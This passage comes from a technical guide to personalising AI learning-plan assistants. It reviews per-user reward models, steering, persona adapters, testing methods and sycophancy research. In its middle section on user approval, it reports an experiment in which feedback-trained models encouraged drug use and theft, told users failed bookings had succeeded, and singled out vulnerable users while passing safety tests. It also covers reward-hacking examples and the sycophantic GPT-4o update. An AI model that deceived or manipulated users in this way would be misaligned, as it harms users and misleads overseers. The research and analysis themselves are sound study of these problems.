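In one test, Li and colleagues replaced ten summary raters' choices with simulated ones, in which seven raters always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The tuned model learned these preferences from the choices alone, and for the three who preferred shorter summaries it wrote nothing. That was correct for the problem as posed, because an empty summary is the shortest possible. A planner could have a similar problem, because Users 1 and 2 both have a negative weight on hours and would give their highest score to a plan that is all practice and takes no time. The builder therefore has to set a minimum number of hours outside the reward.

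In another test, with six simulated users, GPT-4 preferred P-RLHF's answers to an ordinary DPO model's 91% of the time. It also preferred them to answers from an untuned model given the user's true preferences in its prompt 70% of the time. On the PRISM data, GPT-4o played the participants and favoured P-RLHF over DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 cases, although ties counted as wins for both sides.

The real participants in PRISM-X saw much less difference. They picked the first answer from the model with individual vectors 31.8% of the time and the one from the model tuned on pooled ratings 28.5% of the time. The individual model therefore got about 53% of the choices that went to either of the two. After whole conversations, it scored 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the pooled model scored 4.3 points above it, so pooled tuning accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. The remaining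 1.5 points were statistically significant, but people didn't rank the individual model first significantly more often.

Some of the gain over the ordinary model came from longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The individual model still had a significant lead over the ordinary one after adjustment for length, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Both tuned models were also more sycophantic, and participants tended to reward sycophancy.

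PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person, and the rated answers came from 2023 models that had to keep them under 50 words. More data about each person might have produced a larger individual gain, but 46 ratings is more than many learners would give a planning assistant.

#### Inferring a type from a few choices

P-RLHF has to train again before it can give a new user her own vector. Variational preference learning (VPL) avoids this by training a second network, the encoder, to estimate a hidden variable z from a user's past choices. The reward model then uses z to score plans:

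z ~ q(z | past choices), and P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Training rewards correct predictions and, as in other variational autoencoders, penalises estimates of z that are far from a standard distribution. When there is little evidence, the estimate should therefore stay close to what is typical.

In a simplified version, every learner resembles either user 1 or user 2, and a new learner is equally likely to resemble either. She sees plans A and B and chooses B. User 2 would choose B 79% of the time and user 1 43%, so the probability that she resembles user 2 rises to 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.43), or about 65%. If she makes the same choice on a second and a third similar pair, it rises to 77% and then 86%.

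#### Shared features with personal weights

In the example of users 1 and 2, both users' rewards depend on the same features and only the weights differ. Several methods work this way, with the general formula

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · f_1(x, y) + w_u2 · f_2(x, y) + …

Each f is a feature that the model scores for everyone, and w_u holds the weights for user u. *FaST* (2025) uses named features, such as how practical or abstract an explanation is. For a learning plan, features might also include session length and how soon the plan introduces data from the learner's job.

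Suppose a new learner starts with the average weights, (1.25, −2), and chooses A over B. Training adds to her weights the difference between the plans' features, (0.4, 0.5), multiplied by one minus the probability the model gave her choice, so a more surprising choice changes the weights more. The model gave A a probability of 38%, so the multiplier is 0.62. With a learning rate of 1, her weights become about (1.50, −1.69), and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 44%. It rises to 50% after she chooses A a second time and 55% after a third.

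Adapting the assistant to a user requires changing only a few numbers, so it takes far less data than learning a whole model. But choices are noisy, and User 1 has only a 19% chance of picking A three times in a row. Repeating one type of pair also reveals little about the separate weights, because A has both more practice and more hours. The builder can learn more by including pairs that differ in only one feature.

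#### One model for each user

At the other extreme, each user can have their own adapter, so that a layer uses W + B_u A_u and only that user's choices affect B_u and A_u. In the closest test of this approach, Dong and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each user's choices. This was the second most accurate of the eight methods they compared. A reward model that combined shared training with a user vector, as P-RLHF does, was up to 6% better.

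However, the separate models were trained on a lot of data. Dong and colleagues' upper bound for new users was a model trained on 100,000 choices by the same user. A learner who compared one pair of plans a week would need more than 1,900 years to make that many. An adapter trained on a few dozen choices could easily memorise them and learn nothing that applies to the next plan.

#### Brief training at the time of use

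Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise called preference-aligned test-time training, or P-TTT. The builder first trains a reward model on many users. When a particular user arrives, the software runs through her past choices and makes a small change to some of the weights for each one:

W_new = W_old + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is the list of internal activations at the last token of an answer, v is a direction that corresponds to high reward in the model, and η is the step size. The formula gives the weight change directly, so the slow backward pass of ordinary training isn't needed. The model then scores new answers with the changed weights, without processing the old choices again.

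This raises the scores of answers that resemble the ones she chose. If k held only the two features of a plan, choosing A over B would give a difference of (0.4, 0.5). A new plan with 60% practice and seven hours a week has a dot product with this difference of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.59, while one with 20% practice and two hours has 0.18. With a step of 0.5, the first plan's score rises by about 0.30 and the second's by 0.09. If she had chosen B, both scores would have fallen by the same amounts. Reversing the labels changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions, compared with 14% when the model only read the choices.

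Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of simulated preferences. Two of the sets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, contain users who value different qualities in an answer, and PersonalLLM builds its users by combining existing reward models. These are the results with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
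| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Written summary of past choices | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Shared reward functions, personal weights | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT was the most accurate on all three, and also with a second small model, Llama 3.2 1B. VPL barely improved on having no personalisation. However, at 61% or 64% accuracy, more than a third of the predictions were still wrong, even though simulated users are usually more consistent than people. P-TTT only scores answers, so the assistant would have to write several plans and show the learner the one with the highest score.

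### Changing how the model writes

Steering acts on the model that writes the answer, by changing its internal activations while leaving its weights alone. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, derive the change from a user's past requests for revisions. For each earlier conversation s, the software records the activations for the first answer and for a revised answer, and subtracts one from the other. It then averages the differences and adds the result when the model writes something new:

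d_s = h_s(revised) − h_s(first)

v_u = average of d_s over the user's conversations

new activation = old activation + α · v_u

If the statistics learner often asks for shorter sessions, each d_s should contain a shift toward shorter sessions and some topic-specific changes. Averaging the d_s should weaken the topic-specific changes and keep the shift.

Language models played 40 users based on public LinkedIn profiles, and each simulated user held 60 conversations with the assistant. Another model then judged answers on new topics. With the best settings, steering raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. With a gap of that size, the steered model would be expected to win about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered model.

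Only part of that gain came from personalization. In a check on five of the users with Qwen3-8B, steering with the user's own vector scored only 32 to 72 points higher than steering with other users' vectors, which corresponds to winning about 55% to 60% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from changes that most of these users wanted, as in PRISM-X, where pooled tuning accounted for most of the gain.

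UPSHIFT requires access to the model's activations, so it won't work with a model available only through a company's text interface. The builder has to recalculate every vector when the base model changes. A single vector also can't represent a wish for short sessions on weekdays and long ones on Sundays.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, take a different approach that needs no history. They trained a LoRA adapter for each of a few personas, by which they mean ways of helping rather than types of user. A small classifier, the router, selects an adapter based on the current request or conversation.

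During an adapter's training, the adapted model writes a response, which receives either a criticism or a reply from a simulated student. The original model reads the persona's description and this feedback, then calculates its own probability for each possible next token at every point in the response. Training moves the adapter towards those probabilities, skipping responses that need no correction.

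The router can also combine adapters. If a user wants warm, concise answers, the warm and concise adapters each get a weight of 1/4 + λ/2, and their opposites, impersonal and thorough, each get 1/4 − λ/2. When λ is 1, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the negative weights move the model away from impersonal and thorough writing. The builder sets λ for each pair using validation data.

For tutoring, Shen and colleagues trained one adapter to explain directly and another to guide students with questions. In one lesson, when a simulated student complained about hearing more facts and asked for a real question, the second adapter posed a problem about a car's acceleration. A model judge preferred adapters selected by a router in 56.2% of tutoring comparisons with adapters trained on persona descriptions but no feedback. On single requests, it preferred the routed adapters in 61.7% of comparisons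 with the base model, which was prompted with a persona description chosen by the same router. Ties counted as half a win.

When simulated students changed their preferred style during a lesson, 76.7% of their replies contained no objection, compared with 79.2% for a system that knew about the change in advance. In lessons without a change, a fixed adapter that happened to suit the student sometimes did better than the router, so choosing an adapter remains a source of error. Shen and colleagues caution that simulated satisfaction does not measure how much people learn.

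### Gains, minorities and safety

Researchers have mostly tested the methods in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. To address this, Dong and colleagues ran eight of the methods on the same three data sets. In two of these, software or language models supplied the preferences. In the third, five people chose between summaries.

On the real raters' data, almost every method did about as well as a shared reward model. The exception was a method that retrieved similar past choices and put them in the prompt; its accuracy was close to that of guessing. Majority votes already matched each rater's choices 81% to 87% of the time, so there was little room for personalisation to help. But where simulated users strongly disagreed, differences between methods reached 36%.

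Average accuracy can hide poor results for unusual users. In one of the synthetic sets, the majority agreed with one user only 33% of the time. The shared reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate model captured them well. The most accurate method overall, which combined shared training with a user vector, captured them only partly. Learning from other people reduces the data needed from each user, but it can also shift predictions for an unusual user towards the majority's preferences.

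Personalising a reward model can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and tuned it on individual users' choices. Its scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% on the synthetic data but hardly changed on the data from real raters. The study tested reward models, not finished assistants, but an assistant trained on such a reward could well inherit the problem. It is safer to apply the same safety and quality checks to every answer and use the personal score only to choose among those that pass.

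Results for new users are less settled. Dong and colleagues gave each method 30 to 300 choices from a new user. Group preference optimisation, which trains an extra network on many users so that it can learn a new user's preferences from a few examples, came close to the model trained on 100,000 choices. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared one. But in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' comparison, group preference optimisation scored 50.3% on PersonalLLM, which is no better than guessing. The two studies used models of very different sizes, and neither ranking would necessarily hold for another model.

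A more general problem is that most of these users were simulated. Kirk and colleagues measured how much this matters by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics and own written statements. Its rankings of the four models closely matched the real ones overall but were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

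GPT-4o also reversed the order of the top two models when it judged the real conversations, placing pooled tuning ahead of individual vectors. Comparing these two models shows whether individual adaptation adds anything. Tests with simulated users can show that a method recovers a preference someone built into the data, but they are much weaker evidence that a real person will notice the difference.

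### Starting with a new learner

Cold start, the problem of serving someone who has given little or no feedback, affects the methods differently.

| Method | Needed from the user | What a new user gets | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | A few answers, or earlier chats to summarise | A plan based on her answers | 530 real people |
| Learned user vector | Ratings or comparisons, then another training run | The generic vector | Simulated users and 530 real people |
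| VPL | Some comparisons | Roughly typical preferences | Mostly simulated users |
| Shared features, personal weights | Some comparisons | Starting weights learned from others | Simulated users |
| Separate model or adapter | Very many comparisons | The shared model | Simulated users and five real raters |
| P-TTT | Past comparisons | The shared reward model | Simulated users |
| UPSHIFT | Conversations with revisions | The unsteered model | Simulated users |
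| Notes with questions and corrections | Answers and corrections | Questions before the first plan | Simulated users |
| Persona adapters | The current request or conversation | An adapter chosen from her first message | Simulated students and model judges |

The opening questions matter most for a learning-plan assistant, because a new learner's available hours, goal and prior knowledge affect her first plan more than any subtle preference does. People also seem to prefer being asked. Participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their stated preferences and judgements at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that make inferences from their chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

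The builder can tune the underlying model on all learners' choices, since pooled tuning produced most of the benefit in PRISM-X. The builder also keeps a separate record of each learner's comparisons, so that it can later train on them individually by learner.

After the user has made a few dozen comparisons, the builder could fit personal weights on a handful of features and use them to rank plans that already meet the shared requirements. The weights should start at the average across users and move only as far as her choices justify. If the weights predict that she wants ever shorter weeks, the assistant should ask her before cutting the plan again.

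One learner won't supply enough comparisons to show whether her personal weights beat the shared model, so the builder has to test this across many learners, on choices that weren't used to fit the weights. The builder also needs to report results separately for learners who most often disagree with the majority, because a good average could hide that the method fails the people with the most to gain from it.

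## When what users approve of does not help them

A learner who always picks the shorter study plan gives consistent feedback, but an assistant that follows that feedback may not help her. She approves of a plan before she knows whether it works. Training reinforces whatever predicts her approval, which includes light workloads and compliments as well as good teaching.

Suppose the assistant writes two kinds of study plan equally often. Full plans have a test every month, and light plans leave out the tests and one hard topic. Learners give a thumbs up to 60% of full plans and 70% of light ones. If the reward is the approval rate and β is 0.1, optimizing the standard RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a light plan by exp((0.7 − 0.6)/0.1), or about 2.7. After one round of training, 73% of plans are light. If the builder collects new ratings and trains again, with the tuned model as the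 new reference, the share rises to 88%. After a third round it reaches 95%, so only 5% of plans still include the monthly tests.

Once most plans are light, learners choose among light plans and may prefer slightly lighter ones, so the drift can continue. For the statistics learner, one round might remove the exercises in week seven, and the next might drop sampling distributions, which she found hard. A later one might add an opening remark about her gift for numbers. Ratings would improve with each change, but no learner would see how far the plan had moved from the original.

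### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains such updates with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

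OpenAI gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the change. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could miss much the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

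The model's sycophancy was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to have volunteers try some models before launch. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

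OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once and doesn't report removing them one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much users' clicks contributed.

### Training on simulated approval

An experiment from November 2024 shows more clearly what training on clicks can do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individually labelled responses rather than pairs. After each round of training, they collected new conversations and labels, continuing until user satisfaction stopped rising.

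The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, even though it had already had safety training. It learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for taking drugs or committing theft. It also learned to tell users that a ticket booking had succeeded when it had failed, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while treating everyone else appropriately. The model read each user's background before answering, so it could learn to flatter dependent users while still giving independent users good advice. Sensible feedback from the other 98% therefore didn't prevent the harmful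 behaviour.

A planner could learn to make the same distinction from user profiles. Suppose learners who describe themselves as easily discouraged give high ratings to praise and short weeks, while more confident learners give high ratings to hard exercises. Training could then lead the planner to write demanding plans for the confident learners and nearly empty ones for the easily discouraged. Ratings would rise in both groups, so reporting them separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

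The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model.

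Williams and colleagues made the vulnerable users in their experiment easy to identify by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write backgrounds implying that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real chat histories would rarely be so obvious. The researchers also admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The results are good evidence that training on user approval can lead a model to target vulnerable users, but they don't show how often this happens in products.

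### Raters, rubrics and profiles

Ordinary preference data seem to push models less strongly towards flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three data sets, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or caution. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the user, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

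The averages hide a large difference between the two data sets on wrong claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters for Community Alignment leaned against it by 2.3 points. The data sets contain different conversations, so we can't tell how much of this difference is due to who judged the answers. But a learner rating her own plan is in much the same position as a Chatbot Arena user, which is another reason to have tutors judge whether a plan is sound.

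Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 positive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a model judge reward agreement. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each, and the one for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric and on a rubric for the opposite value. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases after training on the positive values and 36.9% after training on their opposites. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6.0 points. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions, so a rubric's wording matters more than whether it describes a virtue.

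Adding a user profile had a larger effect and requires no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written for synthetic users. Putting the matching user's one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Another user's profile had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

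Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversation histories instead in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot, about 90 each. The researchers turned these conversations into memory profiles and had five models give personal advice with and without them. Profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama did become more agreeable when it read the full conversations. Because the effect varies so much between models, a builder has to measure it on the model that learners will use.

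A learning-plan assistant needs a profile of the learner for only some tasks. Software could include the profile when the assistant schedules her weeks and leave it out when the assistant marks her exercises. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for correction. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant with memory confirms things that its records don't contain. If the learner wrongly claims that she and the assistant agreed to skip probability, the assistant should correct her.

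### What sycophancy does to people

People tend to rate flattering advice highly, even when it makes their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the other model. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, they also rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

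Users still rate sycophantic chatbots highly after weeks of use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. But compared with the neutral group, they didn't feel better understood by other people or become more intellectually humble. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

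In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. A builder who offers learners a choice of styles should not assume the most popular one gives the best guidance.

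### Felt learning and measured learning

These studies concern personal advice, but education research has found a similar gap between how much students feel they learn and how much they actually learn. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses at Harvard to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups got the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less.

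The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* lists some of the survey statements. The lecture group agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class, had learned a great deal and wished all their physics courses used the same method. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same results. A planner trained on those ratings would have learned to replace exercises with lectures.

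Other studies suggest that the gap depends on the students. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial in which medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that more advanced students may judge their own learning better. An adult who is new to statistics is probably more like the physics students.

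Some evidence also comes from statistics teaching. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two workshops. In the first, students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data. In the second, they heard about the experiment and analysed existing data. The first workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence, but not with better evaluations or greater satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

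Ratings still contain some information about learning, since a learner who is completely lost will usually notice. But effort and confusion lower a rating whether or not they are part of learning, so training on the rating removes them in both cases.

### Rewarding a tutor for holding back the answer

Builders can avoid this by rewarding what a student can do after a lesson. But an immediate test has its own shortcut, because the quickest way to get a student to the right answer is to tell them. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a maths tutor with a reward that discourages this:

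reward = solve rate − λ · (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played the student. After the conversation, the software sampled several final answers from the student, and the solve rate is the share that were correct. A model judge checked whether the tutor had revealed the solution or been unhelpful. GRPO then compared the rewards of eight conversations about the same problem.

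Suppose revealing the answer gives a solve rate of 90% and hints give 60%. Without a penalty, the tutor learns to reveal the answer. Any λ above 0.3 makes hints the better choice, as long as the judge catches the leak. These are the results on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
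| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With λ at 1.5, training nearly doubled the original model's gain and cut leaks by about four-fifths. But the tutor trained with λ at 1.0 leaked more than the one trained at 0.75. Raising the penalty doesn't always reduce leaks, so a builder would have to train and test several versions.

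The weak point is that Llama, the simulated student, can see the whole conversation when it answers, so a tutor can raise the solve rate by getting it to copy. Testing Llama on a new problem a week later without the conversation would prevent copying, but Llama would do no better than before the lesson because its weights don't change during it. This kind of simulated student can show whether a hint is usable, but not whether anyone would remember the lesson.

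### PEARL

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed simulated student. Their software breaks each maths problem into pieces of knowledge, records which ones the student has mastered and updates the record during the lesson. The student also has five traits, including perseverance and attention, which affect how it replies.

A model judge scores each finished conversation on eight qualities: accuracy, not leaking the answer, completeness, manageable difficulty, guiding questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student and emotional support. An incomplete lesson gets zero on all eight. The software averages the scores for each quality and rounds them to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Scores of 0.62 and 0.78 both become 0.7, so training doesn't reward the tutor for small differences in the judge's scores. A small penalty discourages unnecessarily long lessons.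 As in PersonalPlan, the software normalises the scores for each quality separately before combining them.

PEARL started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Training raised its average score from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, its score for not leaking answers from 41.1 to 76.5, and its score for encouraging reflection from 37.0 to 82.6. Gemini 3 Flash, with only a prompt asking for Socratic teaching, averaged 90.4 and scored 80.4 for not leaking answers. The scores came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and may be biased towards a model from its own family, but GPT-5.1, from a different family, also averaged slightly higher than PEARL, at 85.7. On these figures, a builder who can afford a strong general model has little reason to train a tutor this way.

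The scores also measure only how a lesson looks to a judge. Chang and colleagues report that teachers in blind comparisons preferred PEARL to other open tutoring systems. That gives some reason to trust the judge, but teachers can't tell from a transcript what a student would retain. A builder who copies the rewards should also check how the one for emotional support is worded. If it resembles the supportiveness rubric that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, training on it could teach the tutor to avoid correcting mistakes.

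### Later ratings and test results

Because users give their approval before they know whether the advice helped, a builder could ask for ratings later. None of these studies trained a model on delayed ratings, however. A delay helps only if people find out in the meantime whether the advice was good, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that they may not, since three weeks of use didn't make people rate the sycophantic chatbot as less helpful.

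A test can show whether a plan helped a learner, and its result could also serve as the reward. But GRPO compares several plans for the same request, and a learner can follow only one. A builder could instead label each plan by whether its learner passed and train with KTO, as Williams and colleagues did with clicks. Many things besides the plan affect a test result, however. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a better type of plan adds 3, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 390 randomly assigned learners in each group. That is feasible for a large company but not for one school.

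Predicting the result with another model gives faster feedback but brings back the original problem, because the planner can learn to raise the predicted score without improving the actual result. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of tutoring systems, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off. Frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to game, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy. Of the 88 studies they coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, but only 34 reported any outcome for a learner or task. One encouraging exception used reinforcement learning to choose practice problems for high-school students over five months. These students did better on an unassisted final exam than students given a fixed sequence of problems.

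### Limiting the optimisation

The builder can also keep the flawed reward and let it change the model less. In the example of full and light plans, raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the share of light plans after one round from 73% to 55%. If the builder always measures the penalty against the original model, the share stays at that level in later rounds. But the penalty applies to any change in the model's responses, so it limits useful changes, such as clearer explanations, as well as unhelpful ones, such as added compliments.

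Stopping training early has the same drawback. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with rubrics, the gap in inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. Stopping at 250 steps would have avoided almost two-thirds of the final gap, but would also have lost any benefit from the remaining steps. Early stopping is also unreliable, since harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It works better with an independent measure of quality, such as the expert checks that Ye and Benton used to decide when to stop.

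For a learning-plan assistant, limiting what approval can change is probably more effective. If every plan has to meet teachers' requirements before learners rate it, learners' approval cannot remove the required tests. Whether learners should be able to overrule their teachers is a separate question.

The assistant's tone could still drift towards flattery. The builder can check for this by running the same 50 requests after every round of fine-tuning and counting the hours, exercises and compliments in the plans. They should compare these counts with the first model's, because the change from one round to the next may be too small to notice.

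## Testing and releasing the assistant

Some tests of a planner take seconds, but finding out whether it teaches anyone statistics takes months and many learners. A builder should therefore run the quick tests on every version and the longer ones only on versions that pass.

### Rules that every plan has to pass

Software can check a plan's topics against the teachers' list of prerequisites, its hours against the learner's weekly schedule, and its readings against a catalogue of approved material. It should look up the chapter as well as the book, because a model can easily cite a nonexistent chapter of a real textbook.

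If the builder generates 300 plans and finds no violations, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a model that breaks a rule in 1% of its plans would pass all 300 checks only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). With 10,000 learners and weekly revisions, a failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 bad plans a week. The same checks should therefore run on every plan before a learner sees it, and the assistant should generate a new plan whenever a check fails.

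Wen and colleagues let each planner they compared retry after an invalid plan, and counted the attempts. GPT-5.4 and the larger PersonalPlan model needed only one attempt per plan, while three general-purpose planning systems needed about two. Strong models now pass structural checks too easily for the checks to show which of two good planners is better.

### Changing only the learner

A valid plan may still be the same one everyone gets. The profile-swap test checks for this by changing the learner's profile, keeping the request fixed, and comparing the plans. If the statistics learner's new profile describes a programmer who already knows probability, the plan should spend fewer weeks on probability or none.

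Wen and colleagues ran two versions of this test. In one, they took the 97 test questions that came with more than one learner and measured how much the shape of the plan changed between learners. The larger PersonalPlan model scored 0.57, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.47. But the measure doesn't cover what the steps are about, so replacing a step on probability with one on regression would count as no change. A model that writes a different plan every time would also score well, even if the learner's profile had no effect on the plan. To correct for this, a builder can generate two plans for the same profile and subtract the difference between them from the score.

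The other version is more informative. The planner writes one plan for the actual learner and another for a randomly chosen stranger, and GPT-5.4 judges how well each suits the actual learner:

gap = fit(plan written for her) − fit(plan written for a stranger)

Fit runs from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.25 equals one point on the judge's five-point scale. The average fit of the strangers' plans is the first fit score minus the gap.

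| Planner | Fit of her own plan | Gap | Fit of a stranger's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalPlan, 32 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| PersonalPlan, 8 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Four generic planning systems | 0.26 to 0.31 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.20 to 0.29 |

The generic systems gain almost nothing from having the right profile. PersonalPlan gains about one point out of five, but so does Claude Opus 4.6 with only a prompt. The plans that the larger PersonalPlan model wrote for other people fit the learner about as well as the plans GPT-5.4 wrote for her. Much of a high fit score must therefore come from something other than personalisation, so a builder who reports fit without this gain will overstate how personal the plans are.

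The test also has to check whether the plan changes in a sensible direction. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a junior front-end developer and a senior data engineer ask about the same Python error. Each plan sensibly uses examples from that person's work. But the senior engineer goes through four steps before the check on the solution, and the junior developer only two, which seems backwards.

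It therefore makes sense to change one fact at a time and to write down the expected result before each test. If the learner's time drops from five hours a week to three, the plan should cover fewer topics or end later rather than squeeze the same work into shorter weeks. Changing her name or gender should alter the plan no more than repeating the same request would, and if it makes the mathematics easier, the assistant is applying a stereotype.

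### PersonaPath

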